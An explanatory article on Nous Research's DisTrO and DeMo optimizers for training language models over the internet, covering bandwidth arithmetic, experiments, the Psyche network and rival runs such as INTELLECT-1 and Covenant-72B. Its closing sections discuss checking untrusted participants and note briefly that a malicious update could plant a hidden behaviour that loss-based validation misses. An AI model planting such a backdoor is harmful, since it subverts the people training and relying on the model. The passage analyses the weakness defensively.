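# DisTrO: Nous Research's method for training AI models over the internet

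## The bandwidth problem and the claims of the 2024 report

DisTrO, short for Distributed Training Over-the-Internet, is a family of methods for training large AI models on computers linked only by ordinary internet connections. Nous Research, an AI company known for its openly released Hermes language models, announced it in August 2024. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that DisTrO cut the data that processors exchange during training by "four to five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

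Nous started the project because it feared losing access to new versions of Llama, the family of models that Meta gave away and on which makers of open models depended heavily. In the podcast episode *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024), Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous recalled asking, "What if we don't get Llama 4?" Nous could not build a replacement because it did not have 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that large training runs then used. Members of its community were willing to lend their graphics processors (GPUs), but only the internet connected them. Nous later gave the project a political purpose as well, arguing in *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* that the development of superintelligence "cannot be left solely in the hands of a few corporations and oligarchs".

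### What the workers exchange

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model processes a batch of text, and the software computes a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the direction to change it to reduce the model's error. An optimizer, usually AdamW for language models, then uses the gradient to update the parameters. Each cycle is called a step, and a training run takes many thousands of steps.

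Training on a single GPU would take far too long, so developers divide the work. In data parallelism, every worker (a GPU, a server or a whole data centre acting as one unit) holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, so each computes a different gradient. If each applied its own, the copies would drift apart, so the workers first average their gradients and then all make the same change. An operation called an all-reduce gives every worker this average, and standard training performs it at every step.

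The gradient has one number per parameter, so for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per number, it occupies 2.4 gigabytes (GB). The amount of data that crosses the network depends on how the workers organize the all-reduce. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas. In the naive scheme, each of N workers sends its whole gradient, of size M, to every other worker, so each worker sends (N − 1) × M and receives the same amount. With 32 workers, that is 31 × 2.4 = 74.4 GB in each direction per step.

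A ring all-reduce does the same job with much less traffic. The workers form a circle and cut the gradient into N pieces. The pieces travel round the circle once, with each worker adding its own numbers, until every worker holds one finished piece. The finished pieces then travel round again so that every worker gets all of them. Each worker sends and receives 2 × (N − 1)/N × M, or about 4.65 GB in the same example. A theorem by Patarasuk and Yuan, restated in *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023), shows that in any all-reduce at least one participant must receive that much, so the ring uses as little traffic per worker as an exact average of full gradients among the workers allows.

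If a step lasts two and a half seconds, as in the ordinary run that Nous used for comparison, moving even 4.65 GB per step requires a link of about 15 gigabits per second for each worker. That assumes the transfer can fill the entire step. In practice, as Avesani and colleagues describe, the traffic comes in bursts between stretches of computing, so the links must be even faster. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at around 60 megabits per second (Mbps), about 250 times too slow. Epoch AI estimates that at that speed, plain data parallelism would need about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters. Developers have therefore put their GPUs in one place and connected them with expensive special-purpose links.

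### Synchronizing less often or sending less

Workers can get around the bandwidth problem either by synchronizing less often or by synchronizing at every step and sending much less data each time.

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), makes synchronization rare by letting each worker train its own copy of the model alone for hundreds of steps with AdamW. Each worker then calculates how much its parameters have changed since the last exchange. The workers average these changes, a second optimizer applies the average to the shared model, and all workers resume training from the updated model. With 8 workers and 500 steps between exchanges, a model of 150 million parameters reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation and data reached 15.30 and communicated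 500 times as much.

The copies drift apart when they synchronize rarely, which makes the model worse. When Douillard and colleagues lengthened the interval from 50 steps to 1,000, perplexity rose by 2.9%. The penalty also grows with the number of workers. Epoch AI, drawing on later measurements, equates going from one worker to eight with losing a third of the training compute, and a rough extrapolation to 10,000 workers gives a run that needs six times as much computing as a centralized one. Each exchange is also still full size, so the factor of 500 is an average over many steps with no communication and one very large transfer.

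DisTrO still exchanges data at every step but makes each message smaller. Peng and colleagues wrote that their saving did not rely on "amortized analysis", meaning that it applies to each step separately, with no large transfer at the end of an interval.

### The August 2024 experiment

To test the method, Peng and colleagues trained the same model twice. It had 1.2 billion parameters and followed the design of Meta's Llama 2, scaled down to 16 layers. Each run used 32 H100s, each holding the whole model. The runs lasted 25,000 steps of about 4.2 million tokens (word fragments), for a total of 105 billion tokens per run. The text came from Dolma, a public training corpus. One run used AdamW with all-reduce. For the other, the team replaced AdamW with DisTrO-AdamW, turned off every all-reduce and kept the other settings the same.

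The DisTrO run ended with a loss (the error that training tries to reduce) of 2.373, compared with 2.449 for AdamW. Each GPU received 86.8 MB per step, 857 times less than the 74.4 GB listed for AdamW. The team also tested both models on six standard multiple-choice tests. They included TinyLlama, a similar public model, at the same point in its training to check that their baseline was sound.

| Test (% correct) | AdamW with all-reduce | DisTrO-AdamW | TinyLlama |
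|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 24.5 | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 47.6 | 46.2 | 44.9 |
| HellaSwag | 43.3 | 47.3 | 43.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 29.0 | 30.6 | 30.0 |
| PIQA | 69.5 | 71.7 | 67.5 |
| WinoGrande | 51.6 | 54.1 | 53.7 |

DisTrO scored higher on five of the six benchmarks. Some of these results are weak evidence because all three models scored close to chance, as on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, and WinoGrande, where they have two. The results support the claim that DisTrO matched ordinary training at this size, but they are weaker evidence that it does better. There was one run of each kind, and the paper describes no search for the best AdamW settings, so a better-tuned baseline might have matched DisTrO.

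The DisTrO run also took longer, at 19.8 hours against 17.1. Peng and colleagues do not explain the difference or describe any slow or long-distance link between the 32 GPUs. The experiment tested how little data the workers could exchange and still train the model effectively, and the paper discusses the internet only in a worked example.

The paper's largest omission was the algorithm DisTrO used to choose and compress what it sent. Nous promised to release code and a full account later, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment for the first three months. In December 2024 Nous published DeMo, an optimizer that it called the original idea behind DisTrO. Ecosyste.ms' *DisTrO* page, which copied the project's public description that month, still listed the DisTrO paper and code as "Coming Soon".

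The team acknowledged that it had no theory of why the method worked. Models of 50 million and 300 million parameters converged less well, and 1.2 billion was the smallest size at which DisTrO worked consistently. The reported experiment covered only one model size, so the team did not know whether the bandwidth saving would grow, shrink or stay the same in larger models. They guessed that it would grow, and speculated that a model might become ten times larger while its workers still exchanged about 100 MB per step.

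### What the factor of 857 compares

The abstract's figure of "four to five orders of magnitude" is higher than the experiment's factor of 857, which is just under three orders. The paper also gives figures of 1,000 to 3,000 times for pre-training with carefully chosen settings, and up to 10,000 times for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. These come from what the team called preliminary tests, for which it gave no data, and even the highest only reaches the bottom of the abstract's range. The project's own web page gave a lower range, "three to four orders of magnitude", which Willison (2024) quoted in *NousResearch/DisTrO* the day after the release.

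The 74.4 GB baseline listed for AdamW is exactly 31 times 2.4 GB, the amount each GPU would receive if all 32 sent their full gradients to one another. Peng and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at the figure, or whether they measured it, but other parts of the paper suggest that it assumes this kind of exchange. A footnote puts the gradients that GPUs share at roughly the model's size multiplied by the number of GPUs. Peng and colleagues also calculate the DisTrO figure of 86.8 MB as 31 messages of 2.8 MB, in what they call a "naive peer-to-peer scenario".

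Few real clusters exchange gradients that way. Ring and tree schedules are widely used and move about the same total amount of data as each other, so the AdamW run probably moved far less than 74.4 GB per GPU. A ring all-reduce would deliver about 4.65 GB to each GPU, roughly 54 times DisTrO's 86.8 MB. That ratio is calculated from the published numbers, and Nous has not reported it. The company's researchers changed their accounting soon afterwards. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) lists ordinary AdamW at 2,416.6 MB per step for a model of about the same size on 64 GPUs, which counts one copy of the gradient rather than 63.

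The number 857 is the ratio between a full gradient of 2.4 GB and the 2.8 MB message that a DisTrO worker produces. Much of that advantage disappears on the receiving side, because every worker in the arrangement Nous described receives every other worker's message separately. A ring instead adds the gradients together as they travel.

If 32 workers trained the same model with DiLoCo, running a ring all-reduce once every 500 steps, each would receive about 9 MB per step on average, roughly a tenth of DisTrO's 86.8 MB. This comparison covers only data volume, not the quality of the resulting model, because Douillard and colleagues had tested nothing larger than 400 million parameters. DisTrO's advantage over DiLoCo in 2024 was that it kept the copies of the model in sync and avoided the large periodic transfer, neither of which the headline figure measures.

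Early coverage mostly accepted Nous's numbers. The Decoder opened by reporting a reduction of "up to 10,000 times". VentureBeat repeated the comparison of 86.8 MB with 74.4 GB and added that DisTrO came with "a slight loss in overall performance", although the published scores show a small gain. It also noted that the authors had not fully revealed their algorithm. Clark wrote in *Import AI 384*, a newsletter on AI research, that DisTrO "could be a big deal, or could be a nothingburger".

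### From 32 GPUs to home connections

Willison thought the announcement could open the way to projects like SETI@home, in which volunteers lent their home computers to the search for extraterrestrial signals. Thousands of people could contribute their GPUs to one model, he wrote, if DisTrO "works as advertised". Peng and colleagues supported the idea with a calculation that assumed a home line with 100 Mbps of download and 10 Mbps of upload, and central servers that collect each worker's message and pass the messages on. Uploading 2.8 MB then takes 2.24 seconds and downloading 86.8 MB takes 6.94 seconds. Because the two can happen at once, the team counted 6.94 seconds of communication per step.

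That transfer is slow compared with the computing. Each step in the DisTrO run took about 2.9 seconds, including communication. On the home line, a worker that finished computing before communicating would need nearly 10 seconds per step, and the 20-hour run would take almost three days. Computing during the transfer would cut that to about two days. Without the servers, each worker would have to upload 86.8 MB per step itself, which would take 69 seconds at 10 Mbps and extend the run to about 20 days.

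Even so, the improvement over standard training is very large. A ring all-reduce on the same line would take about an hour to upload data at every step, so 25,000 steps would take close to three years. A saving of 54 times is enough to make the run possible, though still slow. The example assumes that every home has an H100 or something equally fast. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that training larger models on consumer cards with less memory would be difficult without combining DisTrO with methods that split a model between machines.

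The number of participants is a further difficulty for the SETI@home idea. In a ring, each worker never receives more than twice the size of the gradient, however many workers join, but in the arrangement Nous described, the amount grows with every new worker. If each message stays at 2.8 MB, the saving over a ring is about 1,714 divided by the number of workers, so it disappears at around 1,700 workers. With 1,000 home users, each would download 2.8 GB per step, which takes almost four minutes at 100 Mbps. Servers that added the messages together before passing them on might avoid this, but the August paper did not test such a scheme. The saving is larger for small groups of large sites. Twelve data centres, each acting as a single worker, would each receive about 31 MB per step, about 140 times less than with a ring.

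## How DeMo compresses what workers send

DeMo, short for Decoupled Momentum Optimization, supplied much of the algorithm missing from the August report. Peng and Quesnelle wrote the December 2024 paper with Diederik Kingma, co-inventor of the Adam optimizer on which AdamW builds. Three researchers from the University of Texas at Austin joined them for a longer version, published in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR. To the basic algorithm and two large training experiments from 2024, it added the convergence theorem, comparisons with tuned rival methods, and ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a method to find out what it contributes).

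### One training step

Every worker starts a step with the same parameters x but with its own momentum buffer m, a running sum of past gradients that gradually fades. It computes a gradient g from its own batch of text and adds it to the buffer:

m ← βm + g

The momentum coefficient β sets how fast old gradients fade. The main experiments set it to 0.999, so each step removes a thousandth of what the momentum buffer held. Standard data parallelism would average the gradients across workers at this point. DeMo skips that exchange and lets the workers' buffers diverge, which is why its full name is Decoupled Momentum.

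The worker then cuts its buffer into blocks. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, which divide into squares of 64 × 64, or 4,096 numbers. A discrete cosine transform (DCT), the operation that JPEG compression applies to images, rewrites each block B as a sum of wave patterns:

Q = P B Pᵀ

Here P is a fixed 64 × 64 matrix whose rows are cosine waves of rising frequency, and Pᵀ is its transpose. The 4,096 numbers in Q, called coefficients, give the strength of each pattern in the block. This step loses no information, because Pᵀ Q P returns B exactly.

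The compression comes from top-k selection. In each block the worker keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero, and sends the survivors with their positions. It also decodes its own message and subtracts it from its buffer:

m ← m − α Pᵀ Q̂ P

Q̂ is the block of kept coefficients. The 2024 version always subtracted the whole message (α = 1), and the revision allows any α between 0 and 1.

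An operation called an all-gather then delivers every worker's message to every other worker. Each worker averages the coefficients, applies the inverse DCT and arrives at the same shared momentum m\*. It updates the parameters with

x ← x − η(sign(m\*) + λx)

where η is the learning rate and λ is weight decay, a slight pull towards zero. The sign function turns each entry of m\* into +1 or −1, so the messages determine only the direction in which each parameter moves, and every parameter moves equally far apart from the decay. Because all workers decode the same messages, their copies of the model stay identical while their buffers differ. The code that Peng and colleagues released works as an ordinary PyTorch optimizer, and the only other change a developer has to make is to switch off the usual all-reduce.

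### What happens to the part that stays behind

If a block holds just the four numbers (4, 3, 2, 1), its DCT coefficients are about (5, 2.23, 0, 0.16). The first coefficient measures a flat pattern, in which all four numbers are equal, and the second measures a downward slope. With k = 1, the worker sends only the 5. The receivers reconstruct (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), and the sender subtracts the full message from its buffer, leaving (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5). Sending this one number changes all four parameters, whereas without the transform the worker would have sent the 4 and changed only the first parameter.

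If the next gradient is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), its only non-zero coefficient is 1. Adding this to the remainder gives coefficients of about (1, 2.23, 0, 0.16). The slope coefficient is now the largest, so the worker sends 2.23. The two messages together reconstruct (3.96, 3.10, 1.90, 1.04), close to the original block.

Whatever is left out of one message can therefore be sent in a later one if it becomes large enough. If successive gradients keep pointing in the same direction, the corresponding coefficient grows until it ranks among the top k, while noise that changes sign from step to step tends to cancel out. The unsent remainder decays at each step, losing half its size in about 690 steps at β = 0.999 but in fewer than seven at the more usual 0.9. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' finding that 0.999 worked significantly better than 0.9 once subtraction was on.

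Engineers call this technique error feedback. *SCAPE* (2026), a paper on another compression method, groups DeMo with earlier schemes that combine error feedback with sparse messages. The earlier schemes usually store the unsent remainder in a separate buffer, which takes up scarce GPU memory, whereas DeMo reuses the momentum buffer.

### The 300-million and 1-billion-parameter runs

For the main experiments, Peng and colleagues trained models of about 320 million and 1.18 billion parameters with OLMo, an open framework for training language models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of the Dolma corpus, using 64 H100s. The table gives the results for 64 × 64 blocks.

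| Model and setting | MB sent per GPU per step | Final loss | HellaSwag (%) | ARC-Easy (%) | PIQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M, k = 32 | 29.9 | 2.87 | 37 | 46 | 67 |
| 300M, k = 16 | 14.9 | 2.87 | 38 | 50 | 67 |
| 300M, k = 8 | 7.49 | 2.88 | 38 | 47 | 67 |
| 300M, k = 4 | 3.74 | 2.89 | 37 | 47 | 67 |
| 300M, k = 2 | 1.87 | 2.93 | 36 | 46 | 65 |
| 300M, k = 1 | 0.93 | 2.97 | 35 | 45 | 65 |
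| 300M, AdamW | 636.9 | 2.98 | 35 | 46 | 65 |
| 1B, k = 32 | 110.32 | 2.63 | 48 | 55 | 70 |
| 1B, k = 16 | 55.16 | 2.63 | 47 | 53 | 70 |
| 1B, k = 8 | 27.58 | 2.64 | 47 | 52 | 69 |
| 1B, k = 4 | 13.79 | 2.67 | 45 | 52 | 70 |
| 1B, k = 2 | 6.89 | 2.71 | 44 | 51 | 69 |
| 1B, k = 1 | 3.44 | 2.76 | 41 | 52 | 69 |
| 1B, AdamW | 2,416.6 | 2.73 | 43 | 51 | 68 |

At k = 2, the larger model ended with a lower loss under DeMo than under AdamW, while each GPU sent about 350 times less data. This reduction is of the same general size as the 857-fold figure from August. At k = 1, each GPU sent half as much data as at k = 2, but the loss was slightly worse than AdamW's. Raising k from 8 to 32 made the messages four times larger but barely improved the loss. When messages were the same size, blocks of 128 × 128 did about as well as the smaller ones.

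The savings in bytes are smaller than k suggests. At k = 32, a worker sends one number in 128, but its message is only 22 times smaller than the gradient. According to the published figures, each coefficient and its position take up nearly 12 bytes together, while each gradient entry takes up 2. A position among 4,096 needs only 12 bits, so a tighter format would make the messages considerably smaller.

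The baseline also deserves some caution. Peng and colleagues took AdamW's learning rates from the OLMo project and tuned one other setting on short runs of a billion tokens, because a search over full-length runs would have taken too much compute.

### Which parts of the method matter

In the revised paper, Peng and colleagues tested the components on the 300-million-parameter model, with 20 training tokens per parameter. They found subtraction essential, because with α = 0 the largest coefficients change slowly, so workers keep sending much the same ones and training suffers. Partial subtraction, with α = 0.2, gave a lower loss than removing everything a worker had sent (α = 1). Training was stable at every β tested between 0.95 and 0.999, and 0.995 gave the best result.

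The DCT clearly beat sending the largest raw momentum values at k = 8, 16 and 32. Random matrices, which all workers regenerated at each step from a shared seed, did slightly better than the DCT, so cosine waves have no special connection to neural networks. The DCT spreads each transmitted number over many parameters, and workers can compute its matrices once before training.

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, tested the DCT and the blocks separately in a model of 512 million parameters. The loss was 2.83 with both, 2.87 without the DCT, 2.84 without the blocks, and 3.48 without either, so either one alone gives most of the benefit. They suspect that each stops a few outlying values from dominating a worker's message.

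### The convergence theorem

The 2024 text contained no proof that DeMo converges. In the revision, Peng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average size of the gradient over a run of T steps. A gradient near zero means small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the error, so a bound that shrinks towards zero would show that training converges.

The bound has four terms. Two of them shrink in proportion to 1/√T with a suitable learning rate, and a third, which comes from the randomness of the training batches, shrinks as workers or data per step are added. Compression causes the fourth:

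R√D × √(1 − k/S) / (1 − β√(1 − k/S)) × (β + 2D√(2π/N)(1 + √(S/k)))

D is the number of parameters, S the number of entries in a block, N the number of workers, and R a limit that the theorem assumes the gradient never exceeds. If the workers send every coefficient, k equals S and the term disappears. Otherwise, the part containing N does not depend on T, so longer training cannot remove it. That part also grows with D√D, so it far exceeds R for any realistic model and number of workers. This makes the bound weaker than the assumption that the gradient never exceeds R.

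The stated convergence rate also requires β to shrink like 1/√T. For a run of about 24,000 steps, like those in the table, 1/√T is roughly 0.006, and with β that small the buffer keeps almost nothing from one step to the next. The experiments instead use β = 0.999, which at k = 32 raises the fraction in the middle of the formula from about 1 to about 200. The proof also assumes that all coefficients in a block are equally likely to be among the largest, although top-k selection is most useful when a few dominate. Because of these differences between the theorem and practice, the case for DeMo rests on its experiments.

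### Against tuned AdamW, DiLoCo and PowerSGD

Peng and colleagues conclude that DeMo can replace AdamW "with no noticeable slowdown in convergence", but their later experiments do not support this. For the revision, they retrained the 300-million-parameter model on the smaller token budget and tried eight learning rates and five values of another AdamW setting. They report that DeMo "underperforms AdamW at equal update counts" and that Muon, a newer optimizer, did better than AdamW. DeMo's lead in the 100-billion-token runs may therefore be partly due to an undertuned baseline. The tuned runs were much shorter, though, so they do not show what would happen over 100 billion tokens.

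Peng and colleagues compared DeMo with DiLoCo, another low-communication method. They ran DiLoCo with eight workers, tuned its outer learning rate and varied the interval between exchanges. At similar savings in data received, DeMo consistently reached a lower perplexity. They calculated DeMo's saving at k = 32 as a factor of 16, which is 128 divided by the eight workers. That calculation counts coefficients but ignores their positions and number format. Based on the megabytes in the table, the saving in data received would be a factor of about 3, so the comparison is skewed in DeMo's favour unless DeMo uses a much tighter encoding.

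PowerSGD approximates each matrix of gradients by the product of two thin matrices and sends those instead. It needed 1,000 uncompressed steps at the start to avoid the instability that often appeared with 500, and its quality dropped substantially when the thin matrices had fewer than 16 columns. With 32 columns, its messages were compressed by a factor of about 26. It performed about as well as DiLoCo and slightly worse than DeMo.

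### Tests by other groups

Independent results are mixed. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model with OLMo's standard settings for 10,000 steps on two machines with four GPUs each. Every DeMo setting tested reached a lower training loss than AdamW with full synchronization, and the DeMo runs were about 2.6 times faster.

Sarfi and colleagues, who propose a rival method called SparseLoCo, found the opposite. They trained 512-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens with eight workers. The loss was 2.69 with AdamW, 2.76 with DiLoCo synchronizing every 15 steps, and 2.83 with DeMo at k = 32 or 2.86 at k = 128. DeMo also scored lowest on all three benchmarks, with 32.4% on HellaSwag compared with 36.1% for AdamW.

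Sarfi and colleagues report searching over training settings, so their result agrees with what Peng and colleagues found after tuning AdamW properly. The two teams contradict each other on DiLoCo, and each had an interest in its own method. From and colleagues also ranked DeMo above DiLoCo, but they used DiLoCo's schedule with a simpler optimizer than its usual AdamW, so their result does not settle the disagreement.

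How well DeMo works also depends on the task. In a translation model, From and colleagues got better results by sending randomly chosen momentum entries. Workers don't have to send the positions of these entries, because every worker can generate the same random choice. DeMo did better in image classification. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues (2025) applied DeMo's compression to DiLoCo's occasional exchanges. Cutting k from 32 to 8 made no clear difference to a small language model, whose perplexity went from 36.3 to 35.6, but raised an image model's perplexity from 6.9 to 16.8. They describe the selected coefficients as high-frequency, but their method, like DeMo, selects by size, and in the four-number example above the flat pattern, which has the lowest frequency, was selected first.

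### The download limit

The megabyte figures in the table cover only what each GPU sends. As in the August arrangement, the amount each GPU receives grows with the number of workers, a limit that Peng and colleagues acknowledge for all methods based on top-k selection. In the 1-billion-parameter run at k = 32, each GPU receives 110 MB from each of the other 63, or about 7 GB per step. The full gradient is 2.4 GB, and a ring all-reduce would deliver about 4.8 GB to each GPU. On these figures, DeMo at k = 32 matches the ring's received data at about 44 workers and exceeds it beyond that.

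Measurements by other groups show the same problem. Nedelkoski and colleagues transferred 14 times less data than DiLoCo with two workers, but only 8 times less with four. When From and colleagues moved to 64 machines with four GPUs each, DeMo nearly matched AdamW's loss per step but took substantially longer to reach that loss because of the all-gather.

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller k. At k = 2, the 63 messages total about 430 MB, and the break-even point with a ring moves to around 700 workers. Tighter encoding also helps. Sarfi and colleagues' figures for DeMo work out to 2.5 bytes per coefficient, including its position, which would cut the 7 GB to about 1.5 GB.

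The pseudocode in the revised paper uses a central server to avoid this growth. The server adds up the workers' coefficients, applies the inverse DCT and returns only the sign of each entry. At one bit per parameter, each worker downloads about 150 MB regardless of how many others take part. However, the server has to send that amount to every worker, and the run depends on the server.

Treating each data centre as one worker, with its GPUs averaging their gradients over fast internal links, also limits the download. With eight sites and k = 32, each site receives about 770 MB per step, compared with 4.2 GB using a ring between the sites. A version by From and colleagues treats each machine as one worker and divides the model among its GPUs, so each GPU no longer has to hold a full copy. Peng and colleagues say they designed DeMo mainly for a small number of distant data centres, a much narrower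 use than the thousands of home GPUs suggested by the first announcement.

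## From optimizer to network: what has been trained over the internet

An optimizer like DeMo determines what workers send. A run over the internet also needs a way to connect the machines, hand out the training data, and cope with machines that drop out or cheat. Nous built a network called Psyche to do this. Nous's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche's design and two changes to the optimizer.

### How Psyche runs a training step

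In DeMo as published, every worker waits for the others' messages before it starts the next step. Psyche nodes start the next step immediately and download the messages while they compute. Each update therefore arrives one step late. A node applies the results of step 0 only after it has computed step 1 with the old parameters. If the downloads finish within one step's computing time, communication does not slow the run.

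Nous expects this to become easier as models grow because, it says, messages grow more slowly than the model. The DeMo experiments do not support that claim for a fixed k. The larger model had 3.7 times as many parameters as the smaller one, and its messages were also 3.7 times as large. Bigger models would therefore benefit only if they tolerate a smaller k or if each node processes more text per step.

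Psyche can also send only the sign and position of each selected coefficient, without its magnitude. Nous reports that this makes messages more than three times smaller and that the magnitudes carry "practically no additional useful information". That is plausible, because DeMo already uses only the signs of the averaged momentum when it updates the parameters.

Nodes send these messages directly to each other. Firewalls and home routers normally block incoming connections, so Psyche has both machines try to connect at the same time, which opens a temporary path between them. According to Nous, this works in about 90% of cases, and relay servers handle the rest.

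The coordinator, a program on the Solana blockchain, keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next, and supplies the random numbers used to assign training data to nodes. The training messages do not pass through the blockchain.

Psyche divides a run into epochs of, for example, 500 steps. Nodes join at the start of an epoch by downloading the current model, either from the model-hosting site Hugging Face or in pieces from other nodes. They can leave when an epoch ends, so owners can switch their nodes to better-paying work at fairly short notice. If a node crashes partway through, the other nodes report that its results have stopped arriving, the coordinator removes it, and the network trains on its share of the data again.

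The coordinator also chooses some nodes at random to act as witnesses. Each witness records the results it has received in a Bloom filter, a compact table that includes every result received but occasionally also lists one that wasn't. The witness sends this record to the coordinator, and the epoch stops early if too few witnesses report. The records show that nodes delivered results, but a node could still deliver results that didn't come from honest training.

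### Checking a stranger's work

One way to catch cheating is to give two nodes the same data and compare their results, but results from honest nodes will rarely match exactly. GPUs round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, so even two identical chips can produce slightly different answers. These differences build up over billions of operations.

Compression can make rounding differences larger, because when two coefficients in a block are almost equal, a tiny difference can change which one a node sends. A node's message also depends on its momentum buffer, which in DeMo differs between nodes by design, so a second node cannot reproduce the message from the data and the model alone.

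Nous therefore checks whether two results are similar enough. It combines three measures: how much the two sets of entries overlap, how large the total difference in values is, and how many positions differ. An attacker could get past any one of these, but getting past all three is harder. The threshold is difficult to set because a strict one rejects honest nodes, while a loose one lets an attacker push every update slightly in a chosen direction. Nous said it would need experiments to learn how far such an attacker could influence a model, and called practical verification "still an open problem". Duplicating all the work would also double the computation a run needs.

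Nous began with participants it had approved. Its roadmap starts with a "permissioned testnet", and *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) lists Psyche's first large run among those open only to whitelisted contributors. That run therefore did not test how well the network withstands hostile participants whom Nous had not approved.

### The runs by Nous

In December 2024 Nous was pre-training a model with 15 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the August model. VentureBeat reported that the machines were at several sites in the United States and Europe, and that Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data Group, Crusoe Cloud and the Andromeda Cluster had contributed hardware. When the run was more than three quarters complete, about 57 hours remained, which implies a total of at least nine days. The run used long-distance links, which nothing described in the August report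 had done. The partners supplied data-centre hardware, including H100s, so the run did not test home computers.

Psyche's first run was much more ambitious. Nous planned to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens of web text and code. It chose that size so the model would fit on a single Nvidia DGX or HGX server, which typically holds eight data-centre GPUs, so each participant needed a machine of that class. The full plan would require 4.8×10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), based on a common rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token.

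Consilience seems to have completed only a small part of its planned training. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had processed 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the plan, using about 2.9×10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI lists Consilience among three decentralised runs that used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP. If Consilience is the run at the top of that range, it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 12% of the plan.

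Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* explains the change of course as a move "from provability to performance". Nous considered it proven that Psyche could train a large model over the internet and now wanted better models. It planned smaller experiments to find a good mix of training data, and would train the next Hermes model from one that ByteDance had already pre-trained. The announcement calls Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever, by model and dataset size, but gives no token count or test scores.

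Lidin and colleagues reported poor scores for Consilience. It got 24.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, where guessing would get 25%. INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-trained model a quarter of its size, scored higher on all seven tests. DisTrO may not be the cause. Nous avoided data chosen to raise benchmark scores and left out the usual final phase of training on higher-quality text. The run was also far from finished. Even so, Consilience is evidence that the network could keep a large run going, but not that it could produce a competitive model.

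Nous made a more direct comparison using Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-parameter model built on a ByteDance model. This was post-training, the shorter stage that turns a pre-trained model into a useful assistant. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that Nous trained the model twice, once conventionally with AdamW and once on Psyche with DisTrO. The Psyche run used 24 nodes in data centres and processed an average of 144,000 tokens per second. Nous says its throughput matched that of centralized training because all communication fitted within the computing time.

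The Psyche version also scored higher on a set of tests. Nous did both training runs and the evaluation itself, and did not say in its announcement who operated the 24 nodes. It reported that earlier comparisons had turned out similarly, and released the centrally trained model so that others could compare the two. The runs differed in their optimizer and in how they split the model between GPUs, so the higher score may have little to do with the network. The result is better evidence that DisTrO did no harm in post-training than that it improves models. Post-training is also an easier test than pre-training, because the model already works at the start. And 24 nodes are too few for DeMo's growing downloads to become a serious problem.

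### Runs with other methods

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens using DiLoCo. Up to 14 approved nodes, each with eight H100s, synchronized every 100 steps and sent each number in 8 bits. Lidin and colleagues cite about 38 minutes of computing followed by 8.3 minutes of synchronization, so the GPUs spent about 18% of the time waiting.

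The company Covenant AI and its network of contributors trained Covenant-72B with SparseLoCo, an optimizer that combines ideas from DiLoCo and DeMo. Each participant trains alone for 30 steps, then compresses the change in its parameters much as DeMo compresses momentum. SparseLoCo uses the same 64 × 64 blocks and error feedback, with k = 64, but no cosine transform.

Each transmitted number takes 2 bits and its position takes 12. Lidin and colleagues report a more than 146-fold reduction in data, which matches a baseline of 32 bits per number. The reduction per exchange is about 73-fold when compared with the 16-bit gradients used as the baseline for DeMo. Exchanging data only once every 30 steps reduces the average traffic further.

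They report 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of computing, which keeps the GPUs busy about 94.5% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the limits they also give, 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. With 72 billion parameters, each message is about 2 GB, so a participant that downloads 19 of them receives about 37 GB. That takes ten minutes at 500 Mbps, and finishing in 70 seconds requires more than 4 Gbps. The figures would roughly agree if the limit applied separately to each of a participant's eight GPUs, but few homes have a connection that fast.

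Anyone could join the run without approval, although Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, a newer and more powerful Nvidia chip than the H100. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but at most 20 could contribute to any one exchange, and on average 16.9 did. The cap also limits how much each participant downloads, because every participant receives every selected message, as in DeMo.

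Covenant AI handled untrusted participants differently from Psyche. Its system, Gauntlet, tests whether an update improves the model, without reproducing the computation behind it. A validator applies a participant's update and measures how the loss changes on small samples of text. If the update reduces the loss more on random text than on the participant's assigned text, the participant receives a negative score, which discourages copying. Gauntlet also scales the updates so that an unusually large one cannot dominate the average.

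This approach avoids the problem of rounding differences, but it relies on the validator, which checks only some participants at a time. A malicious update could also lower the loss on ordinary text while teaching the model a hidden behaviour, which a test of average loss is poorly suited to detecting.

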